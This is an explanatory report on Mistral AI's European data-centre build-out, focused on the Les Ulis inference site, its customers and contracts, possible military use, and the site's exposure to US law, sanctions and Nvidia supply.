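| Site | Who runs the building | IT power | Nvidia chips | Use | Status in early December 2026 |
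|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | Eclairion | 44 MW (40 MW in older sources) | GB200 and GB300 | Mainly training | First GB200s in production since February 2026 |
| Les Ulis | Digital Realty | 10 MW | Not disclosed | Inference | Due in the third quarter of 2026, opening unconfirmed |
| Borlänge | EcoDataCenter | 23 MW | Vera Rubin | Mistral Compute | Due in 2027 |
| **Three sites together** | | **77 MW** | | | |
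| Campus near Paris | Joint venture with Bpifrance, MGX and Nvidia | 1,400 MW, Mistral's share unknown | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Planned, possibly from 2028 |

The three sites cover 38.5% of the 200 megawatts Mistral wants by the end of 2027, leaving a gap of 123 megawatts, or about twelve more sites the size of Les Ulis. Heise noted in March that the target exceeded the capacity of the announced facilities. The gap was then 133 megawatts, and Les Ulis is the only named site to have reduced it since.

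Mistral does not appear to have announced another site since its share issue in September. It has made agreements that imply more capacity, but has not said where it will be. Large companies have reserved some of that capacity, and according to The Next Web, Microsoft's July deal will fund Vera Rubin chips for Mistral in Europe. These agreements help with funding and demand, but Mistral still needs buildings with power to house the equipment.

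Mistral could look for the missing megawatts at the sites it already uses. If it took all 60 megawatts Eclairion expects at Bruyères, the gap would shrink to 63 megawatts. Digital Realty's campus at Les Ulis has about 70 megawatts besides Mistral's 10, though other tenants have presumably taken some of it. The Swedish site could also grow beyond its initial 23 megawatts. None of the landlords has announced such an expansion for Mistral, and covering the whole gap this way would take nearly all the capacity they have.

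There is little time to build anything new. In 2025 Olivia Ford of the research firm DC Byte said the French government thought it could cut planning approval for data centres from 18 months to nine, probably only for the biggest projects. A developer that applied in December 2026 and waited nine months would have about four months left for construction. At Bruyères, the first production work came a year and a half after the agreement with Eclairion, which had been developing the site since 2021.

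Most of the missing capacity must therefore come from data centres that are already finished or well under way. That is how Mistral obtained Les Ulis, and finding 123 megawatts the same way would probably mean signing many leases with several landlords. Capacity scattered across sites would suit inference much better than training.

It is unclear whether the 200-megawatt target covers only running computers or also power that Mistral has under contract. Including contracted power would also make the target easier to reach, since a lease signed in December 2027 might count even if the machines arrived a year later.

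Mistral promises a full gigawatt of capacity by 2030 on its product page, while most other accounts give the target as "up to" one gigawatt, which is a much weaker commitment. The named sites would provide less than 8% of a gigawatt. Unless Mistral receives a large part of the 1.4-gigawatt campus, it would need several other sites bigger than any it has now to reach the full gigawatt. The Next Web reports that Mensch has put the cost of one gigawatt at roughly $50 billion (about €43 billion), more than ten times the €4 billion Mistral has announced for its infrastructure.

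### Has Les Ulis opened?

There is no public confirmation that Les Ulis opened in the third quarter of 2026, as scheduled. The announcements came months earlier and describe the site as a plan, and on 10 June Structure Research still wrote that Mistral would take the space.

Reports since then do not establish whether Les Ulis has opened. In September Dagens PS named Borlänge as one of the data centres Mistral was building, but did not mention Les Ulis. Digi24's article on Mistral Large 4 refers to Mistral's data centres in the plural, which could mean that a second one was running, but the article is about training and Les Ulis is for inference. Mistral's timeline of Mistral Compute ends with the first outside customers in March, before the company had announced Les Ulis.

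The lack of a report is only weak evidence of a delay. Mistral could switch on machines in a rented hall without announcing it, and customers using its models over the internet would not notice which building the answers came from. Digital Realty's quarterly results may not confirm an opening either, because landlords of its size generally report new leases as totals and may not name a 10-megawatt tenant.

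The schedule is not a reliable guide either, because the Bruyères cluster started late. Fluidstack promised the first part for the summer of 2025, and Eclairion expected the data centre to be running before the end of that year. Production work began in February 2026, about half a year after Fluidstack's date. In March, Reuters was still reporting that Mistral would bring its first data centre into service in the second quarter, probably meaning the part with the new GB300s.

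At Bruyères, production started seven months after the first racks arrived. If Les Ulis took as long, and its racks arrived on the day of the announcement, production would not start until the end of December 2026. But Les Ulis could reasonably be expected to start faster, because the site is smaller, the building was probably finished, and Mistral already had the software and people experienced in running it. Opening in September was therefore feasible, though a delay of a few months would not be surprising.

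"Opening" could also mean several things. Digital Realty might date it from the start of the lease, whereas Mistral might date it from when the first racks start serving requests. Customers care more about when they can use the full 10 megawatts. At Bruyères, the first outside customers came eight months after the first racks, and some of the GPUs came later still. Mistral could accurately have called Les Ulis open in September with only a small part of the cluster working.

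## Who will use the capacity, and is any of it for the military?

Les Ulis will probably serve mainly people and companies that use Mistral's own models over the internet. Mistral also wants to rent capacity to other AI companies. In the summer of 2026 it sold a lot of computing in advance, but neither of its two big deals names Les Ulis. No public source connects the building with military work. Mistral does supply armed forces, and Mensch defended that business on the day the company announced the site, which is why news reports often mention the two together.

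### Requests from Mistral's own users

One source of demand is Vibe, Mistral's assistant, which the company describes as an agent that goes through a user's inbox and calendar, researches questions, drafts documents and writes software. A subscriber who delegates work to it all day needs far more capacity than someone who asks an occasional question.

Software developers use the same models through an application programming interface (API). Their programs send text to Mistral over the internet and get the model's answer back. Developers don't need their own GPUs and usually pay by the token.

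Businesses that run Mistral's models on their own systems may also need extra capacity from Mistral. For example, a bank might own enough GPUs for an ordinary day but send the excess work to Mistral at the end of a quarter. A smaller company may have neither the GPUs nor the engineers to maintain them, and would send all its work to Mistral.

Other companies' data centres will serve some of the demand for Mistral's models. In September 2026 Mistral and the French cloud company Numspot announced a service in which Numspot hosts and operates the models for businesses and public bodies. Clubic's *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle 100% made in France* reports that they are seeking SecNumCloud approval, which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI gives to clouds it considers secure enough for very sensitive data. A hospital or ministry that needs a cloud with that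 approval would therefore have a reason to choose Numspot's over a general inference site. In August 2026 Mistral also announced that it would explore using the Saudi company HUMAIN's data centres for Saudi customers (Mistral, 2026).

### Will other AI companies rent it?

The longer Reuters story of 28 May reported, citing Mistral, that other AI labs will rent capacity. Broadcasters and newspapers reprinted versions of that story, so their articles are not independent confirmation.

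The wording could refer to this building or to Mistral's whole programme, but the programme is more likely. AI labs need large clusters for training, and Les Ulis is not meant for training. Mistral Compute already sells training capacity elsewhere, and Mistral advertises dedicated capacity that customers can reserve long term. A lab with a finished model could still rent some GPUs at Les Ulis to serve its users, particularly at night.

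If Mistral rents spare GPUs to another lab for a year, it cannot take them back when its own customers need more capacity. It could rent them by the hour instead, but a tenant that might lose its machines at short notice would expect to pay less.

### The services of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Mistral introduced several services that show how it intends to sell inference. The first, Regional Endpoints, lets customers choose whether Mistral processes their requests in Europe or the United States. A European company might choose Europe to comply with rules on personal data or to get faster responses.

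As an exception to this choice, Mistral AI allows limited transfers to sub-processors, outside companies that handle data on its behalf, some of which may be in other regions. The company says these transfers are safeguarded and lists the details separately. A customer with a strict legal duty to keep all data in Europe would need to check that list before relying on the service.

The second service, the Priority Tier, was still in public preview in August. It offers a service level agreement, a contract that commits Mistral to keeping the service available for a certain share of the time, and custom limits on how many requests a customer can send in a given period. Mistral says it is the only European AI lab to offer both a choice of region and guaranteed service.

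Mistral did not give the guaranteed uptime percentage in its announcement. A common figure, 99.9%, would allow about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. The landlord's 99.999% commitment at PAR13 is stricter but covers only the building, and faulty software or broken GPUs can stop a model from answering even when the power and cooling work. To keep its own promise, Mistral needs spare machines, preferably at a second site. Les Ulis and Bruyères could each take over European requests if the other failed, though the company has not described such an arrangement.

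#### Hosting a Chinese model

Mistral also said it would host open models from other developers, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. NVIDIA had already said in 2025, when Mistral Compute was still a plan, that customers would be able to use it to run other providers' open-source models.

GLM-5.2 can take in a million tokens at once, and The Next Web gives its price as $1.40 per million input tokens. An agent session of 200 turns with 27,000 input tokens each, about the average in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, would cost around $7.50 for input alone if the provider gave no discount for text the model had already processed.

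Mistral's reason for offering a competitor's model is that customers use several models for different jobs and want the same regional controls for all of them. Matan Grinberg, who runs the American coding company Factory, said in the announcement that the arrangement made it easier for Factory to comply with rules on where data is kept. The arrangement also helps Mistral keep its GPUs in use when a customer prefers another company's model.

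Mistral markets the service as sovereign, although its first model is Chinese. Z.ai has released the model's weights, so Mistral can run it on its own machines without sending customers' data to Z.ai. The Next Web distinguishes where the weights run, which Mistral offers control over, from where they came from. A locally hosted model can still have learned political bias or unsafe coding habits in training. Customers can test for these, but they cannot inspect each of the model's hundreds of billions of weights.

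A small site makes it harder to offer a wide choice of models. Each model takes up GPU memory even when few people are using it, and Les Ulis probably has only 43 to 71 GPU racks. Mistral may therefore run the popular models there and the less popular ones elsewhere.

### How a European Compute Unit works

The third part of the August announcement was a way to pay for data centres that do not exist yet. A European Compute Unit (ECU) is Mistral's contract for selling future capacity. It works roughly as follows:

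1. A large company commits to buying computing from Mistral over several years. Lacroix told European Business Magazine that the term is about five years with no early exit, according to The Next Web.
2. Mistral adds the commitments together and uses the total to decide how much capacity to build, where, and for whom.
3. Mistral shows lenders and investors the signed commitments when it raises money for the buildings and machines.
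4. When the capacity is ready, the units become access to it. The buyer can use them for any of the products on Mistral Compute and change the mix as its needs change.

If a data centre opens a year late, the buyer cannot cancel and has to find computing elsewhere in the meantime. How serious this is for the buyer depends on details Mistral has not published, including how much buyers pay before delivery and whether they are compensated for delays. The Next Web notes that the capacity, prices and delivery dates are also secret, so nobody outside the deals can tell how large the commitments are.

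#### Why banks care about advance orders

A signed five-year contract with a large company makes a project's income much more predictable, which matters most to banks when they make limited recourse loans, like the one for Bruyères.

If buyers had committed to pay €80 million a year for five years, a site like Les Ulis would have €60 million a year left to repay a bank loan after the €20 million assumed earlier for space and electricity. At 7% interest, that would repay a loan of about €246 million, most of the €300 million assumed for equipment.

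If buyers had committed to only €40 million a year, half as much, €20 million would be left after the same running costs, enough to repay a loan of €82 million. Halving the orders cuts the possible loan by two-thirds because the rent stays the same. Mistral therefore has a strong incentive to sign up enough buyers to fill most of a site before it borrows.

The five-year term also roughly matches the useful life of the GPUs. A buyer that has agreed a fixed price will keep paying it even if newer chips make computing much cheaper after two years. Mistral could reduce this risk by letting customers move their units to newer machines, but it has promised flexibility only between products. In return for the commitment, the buyer gets capacity at a time when GPUs are scarce, and some influence over where Mistral builds.

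### The first five buyers

The first five organisations to sign were ASML; Amadeus, a Spanish travel-booking software company; the French IT consultancy Capgemini; the French shipping group CMA CGM; and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution.

The Next Web objects that two of the five are not ordinary customers. ASML led Mistral's share issue in 2025, so it gains if the advance orders help Mistral grow. It invested again in September 2026, a month after the ECU announcement. Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state, which wants a strong French AI company for political reasons. Caisse des Dépôts also co-owns Bpifrance, which has bought shares in Mistral and lent it money.

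The objection is a good one if the orders are meant to show how many companies want Mistral's computing, because a shareholder may accept a worse price than another customer would and get some of the benefit back through its shares. Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, explained the institution's support mainly by Europe's need for technological independence and said little about how it would use the machines.

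ASML's reason for signing matters less for borrowing, because it doesn't affect whether ASML is bound to pay or can afford to, which is what a bank wants to know. An order from a rich shareholder or a state institution may reassure a lender more than one from a financially weaker company with no ties to Mistral.

The other three are better evidence of commercial demand. CMA CGM's chairman, Rodolphe Saadé, said that thousands of its employees were already getting Mistral's tools, in customer care and other areas. Luis Maroto of Amadeus stressed the need for dependable long-term capacity. Capgemini could use the computing in projects for its clients. But these statements come from Mistral's own announcement, where chief executives seldom criticise the supplier, and without amounts readers cannot tell whether the three account for most of the orders or almost none.

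### Microsoft as a customer

Microsoft also became a customer for Mistral's computing on 21 July 2026, three weeks before the ECU announcement. In a joint press release, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a multibillion-dollar agreement to expand AI infrastructure in Europe. Mistral is to add thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, which the companies describe as a shared platform for training, inference and large-scale deployment, and Microsoft has committed to using part of the expanded capacity.

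Microsoft wants the GPUs to develop AI and deliver its own cloud and AI services, according to the summary points in Microsoft and Mistral's release. It already combines its own data centres with leased ones and capacity from other providers, and Mistral would be another. The arrangement partly reverses their earlier relationship, in which Mistral rented machines from Microsoft. It also makes Microsoft, an American hyperscaler, one of the main customers of Mistral, which promises Europe an alternative to hyperscalers.

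The release does not give the exact sum, how long the agreement lasts or when Microsoft pays. Microsoft did not take shares in Mistral as part of the deal, according to The Next Web.

The agreement also puts more of Mistral's models on Microsoft's platforms. Microsoft Foundry, a service for building AI applications, offers Mistral Medium 3.5 and OCR 4, a model that reads documents. Medium 3.5 is also in Copilot Studio, where companies build their own assistants. Customers that need more control can run Mistral's models on local machines, even offline. This may win Mistral customers, but many of their requests will run in Microsoft's cloud or on their own hardware rather than at Les Ulis.

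#### Does either deal involve Les Ulis?

Neither the Microsoft release nor the ECU announcement names a site. Les Ulis is unlikely to be the main location for the Microsoft agreement, because the agreement is too large. "Multibillion" can reasonably mean no less than $2 billion, or about €1.7 billion. That is more than four times the equipment and running costs at Les Ulis, which would come to about €400 million over five years on the assumptions above.

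The hardware and purpose also suggest that the agreement is for sites other than Les Ulis. Borlänge is due to have Vera Rubin chips from 2027, whereas Mistral has not disclosed which chips are at Les Ulis. The agreement covers both training and inference, but Les Ulis is for inference only.

Another candidate is the planned 1.4-gigawatt campus at Fouju in Seine-et-Marne, south-east of Paris. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports that Mistral has secured 96 megawatts there, rising to 200, to train its own models and run its customers' models. Fouju joins Bruyères, Les Ulis and Borlänge as a fourth site, and this is the first figure for Mistral's share of the campus. The campus should open at the beginning of 2028, just too late for Mistral's 2027 target.

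ECU buyers could in principle use Les Ulis, because their units give access to Mistral's products and don't appear to specify a building. But when Mistral announced Les Ulis in May, the site was already due to open within months, and the August commitments are meant to pay for capacity that Mistral has yet to build. The deals are more likely to affect Les Ulis indirectly. If Microsoft and the ECU buyers take much of the space at the larger sites, Mistral will have a greater need for Les Ulis's 10 megawatts to serve its own users.

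### What Mensch said about military AI

Mensch spoke to journalists at the Paris summit on 28 May, three days after Pope Leo XIV published a document criticising the use of AI in war. He said that Mistral favoured peace, but that Europe's rivals and adversaries were using AI and that Europe needed its own capabilities as long as they were a threat. Reuters summarised this as an argument about deterrence.

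He was more specific in an interview the same day. AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) reports that defence brought in 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue and that the company had active contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. AFP discloses in the article that it has a commercial agreement with Mistral.

Mensch said Mistral's agents were useful in military headquarters for combining large amounts of data from different sources, and on the battlefield for coordinating units. AFP added that manufacturers could build Mistral's smaller models into drones and other weapons that work better if they can act on their own.

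Mensch left the limits on such uses to the customer. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he told AFP. He accepted that Mistral was responsible for choosing whom it works with, but thought a defence ministry had far more legitimacy than a software supplier to decide what soldiers may do. The American company Anthropic, by contrast, tried to stop the US government from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

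Mensch's position has some merit. Elected governments answer to parliaments and courts for what their armies do, and most people would not want a private company to be able to disable a country's defences because it disagreed with an operation. But a supplier that sets no conditions relies entirely on having chosen its customers well. Mistral might sell to a ministry it trusts and find a few years later that a new government is using the models in ways Mistral would never have agreed to.

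### How far does this answer the Pope?

Mensch was asked about *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo's first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. In it, the Pope urged the world to "disarm" AI, and he meant more than weapons. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that he also warned of inequality, weaker human relationships and the concentration of power.

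The encyclical makes three main demands about war, according to The Next Web's *Mistral's Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026). People must be able to trace how a decision was made, humans must have meaningful control over lethal action, and international rules must slow the arms race. The Pope also rejected the traditional theory of just war as outdated and accepted military force only for "self-defence in the strictest sense".

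The two men agree that a country may defend itself. The Next Web concludes that they differ over what self-defence requires, because Mensch thinks Europe cannot hold back if its adversaries do not. It also says both reject offensive use, but in his reported remarks Mensch spoke of threats and deterrence and named no use that Mistral would refuse.

Much of Mensch's reply does not address the Pope's call for records of every decision and a human in charge of lethal force. Europe could have its own military AI and still insist on both safeguards. Europe has a reason to build such systems if its adversaries have them, but that doesn't mean the safeguards would make them useless. Mensch could argue that human control makes a drone too slow against a faster enemy, or that it fails when the enemy jams the radio link. These are serious military objections, but they do not appear in the reports of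 what he said.

The Pope and Mensch disagree mainly about the arms race. If every country arms because its rivals are arming, nobody slows down, and the Pope wants international rules because no country can solve this alone. Mensch's best answer would be that such rules do not exist yet, and that some states might sign them and cheat, leaving Europe weaker for having waited. Someone who accepts that argument can still support negotiations, as governments have often done with other weapons while still building them.

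Asked about AI escaping human control, Mensch also told AFP that Mistral always deploys its systems where "we can unplug them". That is plausible for a data centre but fits military use poorly. Mistral cannot unplug a model running on an isolated military computer or inside a drone in flight, although the army that owns it might be able to.

### Where the French forces run Mistral's models

France's armed forces have worked with Mistral since at least March 2025, when Lample signed a first agreement with AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. The ministry said at the time that the aim was to secure France's technological leadership and sovereignty in defence. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, open to the armed forces and to public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service.

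Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reported that Mistral said the models would run on "France's own infrastructure". Mistral also planned to adapt models using defence data. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* took the phrase to mean the state's own systems instead of foreign or commercial clouds. According to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*, which relays a report in L'Usine Nouvelle, the ministry stressed that the technology would run only on French infrastructure.

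The phrase could mean machines that the state owns or just machines in France. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* mentions both installation on the ministry's premises and private clouds, which an outside company can host. Still, a hall rented from an American-owned landlord would be a strange choice for an agreement that both sides presented as a way to keep full control of the data.

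The French Ministry of the Armed Forces also has its own classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, which it announced in October 2024 for Mont-Valérien, a military site at Suresnes, just west of Paris. It would have no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearance would maintain it. The ministry expected it to be fully working by the end of 2025, and its agreement with Mistral began that December. Army Recognition describes Asgard and Mistral's models as parts of the same national effort. Asgard is therefore a plausible place to run the models on secret data, though neither the ministry nor Mistral has said publicly that it is used this way.

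Most of the expected work is clerical. The Insider lists transcription, translation and help with analysing documents. Army Recognition infers from the agreement's scope and Mistral's products that staff could use the models to summarise orders, search maintenance records and turn scanned field reports into searchable text. But Mistral (2026) also lists robotics, automation and embedded systems among its research topics with AMIAD. Separately, Mistral has worked since February 2025 with the German defence company Helsing on models that link a machine's visual input to its actions.

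### Is there any link to Les Ulis?

No public source says that a military customer will use Les Ulis. Mistral's announcement mentions inference, control over capacity and security, but not defence. AFP's interview covers the military business in detail but does not mention the data centre. It describes the contracts with the Singaporean and Luxembourg forces without saying where they run the models.

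The RTÉ (2026) article gives no evidence that the data centre is a military project, though readers could reasonably take it for one, largely because of how the news was reported. Reuters covered Mensch's answer to the Pope and the new data centre in one story because both came from the same event. RTÉ introduced its version by saying that Mistral had defended military uses of AI as it unveiled the site.

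Mistral also justifies both activities with the same argument, that Europe should not depend on others for important technology. That May, Mensch told French deputies that the army should not let Anthropic's Mythos model scan its software for weaknesses, because the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to undo, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. The argument can support both an army's choice of a French model and a bank's choice of a French data centre, so it is not evidence of who uses which building.

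An army that runs models on its own machines pays Mistral for software and engineers and may use none of Mistral's GPUs. Defence's 10 to 15% share of the company's revenue therefore doesn't mean that 1 to 1.5 megawatts at Les Ulis will go to military computing.

Some indirect military use is still possible. Mistral AI named defence technology among the possible uses of Mistral Compute when it launched the business in 2025, and its partnership with Airbus covers defence as well as civil aircraft. An Airbus employee might use a Mistral model at Les Ulis to translate an unclassified manual for a military helicopter, and nobody outside the two companies would know. Whether that counts as military use of the building depends partly on the definition. A contract naming the site, or an official security clearance for Mistral's part of the hall, would be much stronger evidence of military use.

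France has since moved further towards national control of military AI. In June 2026 the defence minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared it an essential security interest, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). In October, Arcadia, a French programme for military command systems involving Mistral, Thales and Safran, failed to win EU funding. The project was considered too French for the time being, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

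## How independent of the United States is it?

With its Les Ulis data centre, Mistral is much harder to cut off suddenly than a company that rents its AI from an American cloud. But the site depends on Nvidia for chips and on an American-owned landlord for power and cooling. American authorities would struggle to read customers' data through the landlord, but they could more easily forbid the landlord to serve Mistral or stop Nvidia from selling Mistral new chips.

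French deputies examined such risks in the inquiry where Coquio of Digital Realty testified. Philippe Latombe chaired the inquiry, and its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, presented the findings in July in the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026). Mensch testified under oath on 12 May, just before Coquio, as transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Neither man mentioned Mistral's plans for Les Ulis, which were not yet public, so applying their evidence to the site requires some inference.

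A foreign government or supplier could stop supplies Mistral needs, shut down systems that are already running, or read customers' data. These risks vary between layers of the data centre.

| Layer | Who controls it | Could outsiders stop it? | Could they read data through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | French grid company and producers | Very unlikely | No |
| Building | Digital Realty France, with a parent in Texas | Yes, if American sanctions bound the landlord | Unlikely |
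| Chips | Nvidia until the sale, Mistral afterwards | New deliveries yes, installed chips probably not | No known route |
| Software | Mistral, open-source developers and Nvidia | Nvidia could withhold updates | Yes, through subcontractors or unrepaired flaws |
| Models | Mistral, and anyone with a copy of open weights | No | No |
| Operator | Mistral, a French company that also does business in the US | Sanctions could cut it off from suppliers | Possibly, through an American court |
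| Customers | Not disclosed for this site | They could take their business elsewhere | Only their own data |
| Capital | Founders and investors from several continents | They could withhold new money | No |

### Electricity and the landlord

Electricity is the input France controls most firmly. The campus is one of eight French data centres connected directly to the transmission grid, and the state controls both the grid company, RTE, and the main producer, EDF. Coquio testified that France exported about 95 terawatt-hours in 2025, almost a fifth of its production. France imports the uranium for its reactors, but no uranium supplier could use that to stop one data centre. However, Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that electricity accounts for only about 10% of the cost of producing tokens, so if Europe supplied only the energy, 90% of the value would go elsewhere.

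The landlord, Digital Realty France, is a French company under French law, but it belongs, through a chain of holdings, to a group based in Austin, Texas, and listed in New York. At the Assemblée nationale hearing, Chatelain asked Coquio to confirm that the parent is subject to American law, and Coquio replied "Tout à fait" (absolutely). He attributed the New York listing to the need for capital. Interxion, the European company that became Digital Realty's business in France, had listed there in 2011 because the London market could not finance such expensive infrastructure.

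American authorities could try to use the landlord's parent company to obtain data or to stop the service. Different laws govern these two actions, and the landlord is much better placed to resist a demand for data than an order to stop the service.

### Does the CLOUD Act reach a landlord?

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, requires communications and cloud providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it outside the United States. Prosecutors need a warrant or another legal order, and the provider must be within the reach of American courts. Storing data in France therefore does not protect it from such an order if an American company holds it.

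The inquiry asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google whether they would have to hand over French data if a judge upheld a demand for it. Only Google's representative gave a fairly clear answer, saying the company cooperates with judges in any country. A Microsoft lawyer had already told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee the data would stay out of foreign hands. Disclosures do happen, but they seem to be rare for European businesses. The president of Microsoft France told the deputies of one case in three years, although the Assemblée nationale report cites company figures showing one in each half of 2025.

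The act covers companies that provide electronic communications or remote storage and processing. Digital Realty provides neither by renting out a powered room at Les Ulis. Its services for connecting tenants' networks come closer to the definition, but they do not give it a copy of what Mistral's machines store. Coquio testified that his company has no access to its tenants' data.

"Control" is the hardest word to apply. Some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the material, while others ask whether it could do so in practice. Digital Realty has no evident right to open Mistral's servers. Its staff could get into the hall, but removing a disk would probably break French law as well as the lease, and a properly encrypted disk would be useless without Mistral's key. So a CLOUD Act demand to Digital Realty for Mistral's prompts and answers would probably fail.

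The landlord holds information about Mistral, including the contract, the electricity readings for each rack and the record of who entered the building. An American court might be able to obtain some of it through the landlord's parent company. The information would show when Mistral expanded and how heavily it used its machines, which could interest a competitor or an intelligence service, but it would not show what customers asked its models.

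American intelligence law may reach further than the CLOUD Act. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies require companies to help monitor foreigners abroad. In April 2024 Congress extended the relevant part to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, initially for two years. That description fits a data-centre landlord much better than the CLOUD Act's does. Companies cannot tell customers about such orders and can publish only broad totals, so a lack of reported cases would prove little. Encryption would still protect data on disks and in cables, but not while a model is processing it. Vincent Strubel, head of the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told the inquiry that processing requires the decryption key to be present alongside the data.

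Mistral itself may be the easier target for a CLOUD Act demand because it controls the data at Les Ulis. It also sells its services in the United States, and an American court might decide that this gives it jurisdiction. Mistral could object that EU data-protection law restricts disclosure to foreign courts, but it would then face conflicting obligations. No such case against Mistral is publicly known.

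### Sanctions and the power to switch off

Sanctions are a greater danger to the building, because the landlord can obey them without accessing any data. The inquiry took evidence from Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025. The sanctions bar American people and companies, including their foreign subsidiaries and employees, from supplying him with goods or services. Guillou could no longer open a Google account, and American travel sites cancelled his hotel bookings. Two insurance businesses in France stopped reimbursing his medical costs, though he saw no American connection in the payments.

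If Washington imposed sanctions with the same wording on Mistral, they would cover Digital Realty France as a subsidiary of an American company. Digital Realty France could cut the cooling or the power, which would make the 10 megawatts useless within minutes. Nvidia and Microsoft would also have to stop dealing with Mistral. Some of its banks might have to as well, since most of the Bruyères loan is in dollars and American authorities can use dollar payments to claim jurisdiction. One of those lenders, BNP Paribas, paid $8.9 billion in 2014 for evading American embargoes.

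The EU's blocking regulation of 1996 forbids European companies, which would include Digital Realty France, to comply with the foreign sanctions listed in its annex, and France can impose criminal penalties on those that do. The European Commission has to add each set of sanctions to the annex, and by July 2026 it had not added those against the court's judges, partly because some member states feared American retaliation. Mistral therefore could not count on the regulation to keep its machines running, although a French court might order the landlord to honour the lease.

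There is no public sign that Washington has considered sanctioning Mistral. Sanctions would cost American investors, Nvidia and Microsoft money, so Mistral's ties to American companies give it some protection as well as exposing it.

Losing the lease would be less drastic than a shutdown, because Mistral owns or leases the computers separately and could move them if it found another hall with 10 megawatts and suitable cooling. Mistral is more likely to lose the lease through an ordinary business decision than through a government order. Digital Realty told the Assemblée nationale inquiry in writing that non-European companies account for 60% of its French revenue (Coquio had said half at the hearing). Hyperscalers make up a large part of that. When Chatelain asked whether he would favour European customers in future projects, Coquio answered that the company is neutral and open to all. If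 space is scarce when the lease ends, Mistral may have to outbid much richer tenants.

### What happens if Nvidia stops selling?

Nvidia supplies the most expensive part of the data centre, the AI chips. Chatelain found that data centres in France buy all their AI chips from Nvidia, and that almost none of the chips' value is added in France. Switching to AMD or Cerebras would still leave Mistral dependent on an American supplier. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made mainly in Taiwan, so a crisis in Asia could interrupt deliveries even if the US government wanted them to continue.

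The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. France has been able to buy them, but the US government sets the terms. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published worldwide rules that sorted countries into groups. France was among the most favoured, while some other EU members faced limits on how many chips they could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rules in May 2025, before companies had to comply. A later US administration could introduce different rules without asking the countries affected.

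Chips already installed at Les Ulis would keep working after a ban on new sales. They do not need Nvidia's permission for each calculation, and Nvidia has said its GPUs contain no remote switch for disabling them. The site would lose capacity gradually as parts failed. Mistral could replace broken parts from its own stock at first, then with parts taken from working machines. If 5% of 4,100 GPUs failed each year without being replaced, about 3,500 would still be running after three years.

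Mistral would probably suffer more from falling behind competitors with newer chips, which could leave the site usable but too expensive to attract customers. How much it lost would depend on whether its European rivals faced the same ban.

Mensch did not claim that Mistral would end this dependence. He said its part of the industry runs from operating servers to building applications on them, with chipmaking further up the supply chain. He mentioned ASML, a shareholder and customer of Mistral, as a European company at that stage. Advanced chip factories need ASML's machines, which gives Europe some bargaining power with Washington, but ASML does not supply the GPUs Mistral needs.

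### Software and subcontractors

Mistral has more freedom in software. Mensch told the deputies that much of cloud computing now consists of knowing how to run open-source software, whose code anyone can keep and modify. But Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's own low-level software, and the company could stop supplying updates even if the old version continued to run.

Evidence about clouds gives some idea of how long an operator could manage without updates. Damien Lucas, who runs the French cloud company Scaleway, said it makes 72 updates a day, many of them for security. According to Strubel, researchers publish about 50,000 software vulnerabilities a year, and attackers exploit a third of them on the day of publication. Microsoft's French technology director thought serious risk would build up over a period measured in half-years, but Chatelain doubted that a cloud could stay properly secure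 for even six months without updates. In a dispute with Nvidia, Mistral would lose only some of its updates and could restrict outside access to the affected machines, so it would have more time than a cloud built entirely on American software, though that time would still be limited.

Data can also leave Europe by a more ordinary route, through subcontractors, because Mistral AI allows some transfers to them outside the region a customer has chosen. The CLOUD Act can apply to an American subcontractor that receives customer data, regardless of who owns the building at Les Ulis. A customer worried about American access therefore learns more from Mistral's list of subcontractors than from the data centre's address.

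### Does the site have SecNumCloud?

Neither Mistral nor Digital Realty has announced SecNumCloud certification for the service at Les Ulis. Mistral did not mention the certification when announcing the site or when introducing its regional service in August. ANSSI awards the certification to a cloud provider's service rather than to a building, so Digital Realty could not obtain it on Mistral's behalf.

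The certificate is meant to protect a cloud from non-European law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU. A single shareholder based outside the EU may own no more than 24% of it, and all such shareholders together no more than 39%. These shareholders may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board. Non-European subcontractors must have no access to customers' data, and the provider must be able to run the service with its own staff.

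Having an American-owned landlord apparently doesn't prevent a company from being certified. Coquio told the Assemblée nationale that certified customers bring in less than 5% of Digital Realty's French revenue, so some certified companies do rent from it, although they may keep their certified services elsewhere. The landlord has no access to the machines, which is consistent with the rule on subcontractors.

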